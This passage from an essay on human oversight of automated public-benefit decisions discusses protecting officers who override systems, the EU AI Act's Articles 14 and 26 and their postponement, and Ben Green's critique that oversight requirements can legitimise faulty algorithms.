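Finally, people who override the machine need protection when they turn out to be wrong. An officer who confirms a bad proposal can say that she followed the system, but if she overrides it and continues a payment to a fraudster, she can be blamed personally. Even a skilled officer might reasonably decide that exceptions aren't worth the risk. A fair manager would judge the decision by what was in the file at the time, and would examine wrong confirmations as closely as wrong overrides. Setting a target for the number of overrides would be a mistake, because staff could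 meet it by making exceptions at random. Officials will need the same protection if they are to use the hardship clauses that Dutch legislators added after the childcare benefits scandal.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these conditions law. Article 14 covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, including those public authorities use to decide who is entitled to essential benefits. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much, interpret their output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

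Article 26 also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Crafa and Scantamburlo note that what these requirements mean in practice is contentious.

These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law that took effect that July, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as benefits and policing, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

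Article 14 gives an officer the technical means to override the system, and Article 26 gives her the authority. Neither requires her employer to keep her in practice or to test whether she can still recognise an exceptional case. Awareness of automation bias may not help much either, because the research on complacency found that instructions don't prevent it. Depending on how strictly a regulator interprets "competence", an agency might have to demonstrate it, for instance with results from planted cases, or might only need a certificate from a half-day course.

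The Act also doesn't cover every system that could erode moral skill. It excludes AI used only for military purposes, so it wouldn't apply to targeting software. It also isn't meant to cover software that merely carries out rules written by people. The system that proposed to stop the hospital patient's payment compared a date with a deadline, so it would probably fall outside the Act, even though an officer can defer to a simple program as easily as to a sophisticated one.

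### Whether oversight rules make things worse

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, argues that requiring human oversight of these algorithms can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies. One of the two main problems he found is that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. They defer to bad advice, override good advice and often can't tell the difference.

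The second problem follows from the first. A policy that requires human oversight makes a faulty system look safe, so an agency can adopt software the public would otherwise reject. If critics say the system treats sick people unfairly, the agency can reply that an officer reviews every case. When a sick person loses her money, the agency can blame the officer. *Intelligent AI Delegation* uses Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame for a system they can't really control.

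Green wants to shift the burden from the officer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to explain why using one is appropriate and provide evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan.

Green's first claim may be too pessimistic. The child-welfare staff in Allegheny County were less likely to follow the faulty risk scores, though they could check a score against what the caller had said. Green also ran an experiment with Yiling Chen, which Agudo and colleagues describe, in which people predicted defendants' behaviour most accurately when they made their own prediction before seeing the algorithm's. But Fogliato and colleagues call the gain marginal, and a marginal gain wouldn't make a bad system safe.

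A better reply is that approval in advance can't replace judgment about individual cases. A public review might well have discovered that the claims system ignores hospital letters, and the agency could then have fixed it. But the review wouldn't have anticipated every house fire, prison sentence or family emergency that could excuse a late form, so somebody still has to notice those when they happen. Green could accept this and still insist that the agency prove its officers do notice them.

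Oversight can also give legitimacy to a system that deserves it. If the software makes fewer mistakes than the officers did, and the officers catch some of its mistakes, claimants are better off. The public may be right to find the officers' presence reassuring, even if it overestimates how many they catch.

Green's second point also applies to measures for preserving skill. An agency could hold an afternoon of moral exercises every year and describe it in a brochure while still leaving each officer with four hundred claims. Regulators could make that harder by requiring agencies to publish how many planted cases their officers catch. An agency whose officers missed most of these cases could no longer claim that its officers were a safeguard.
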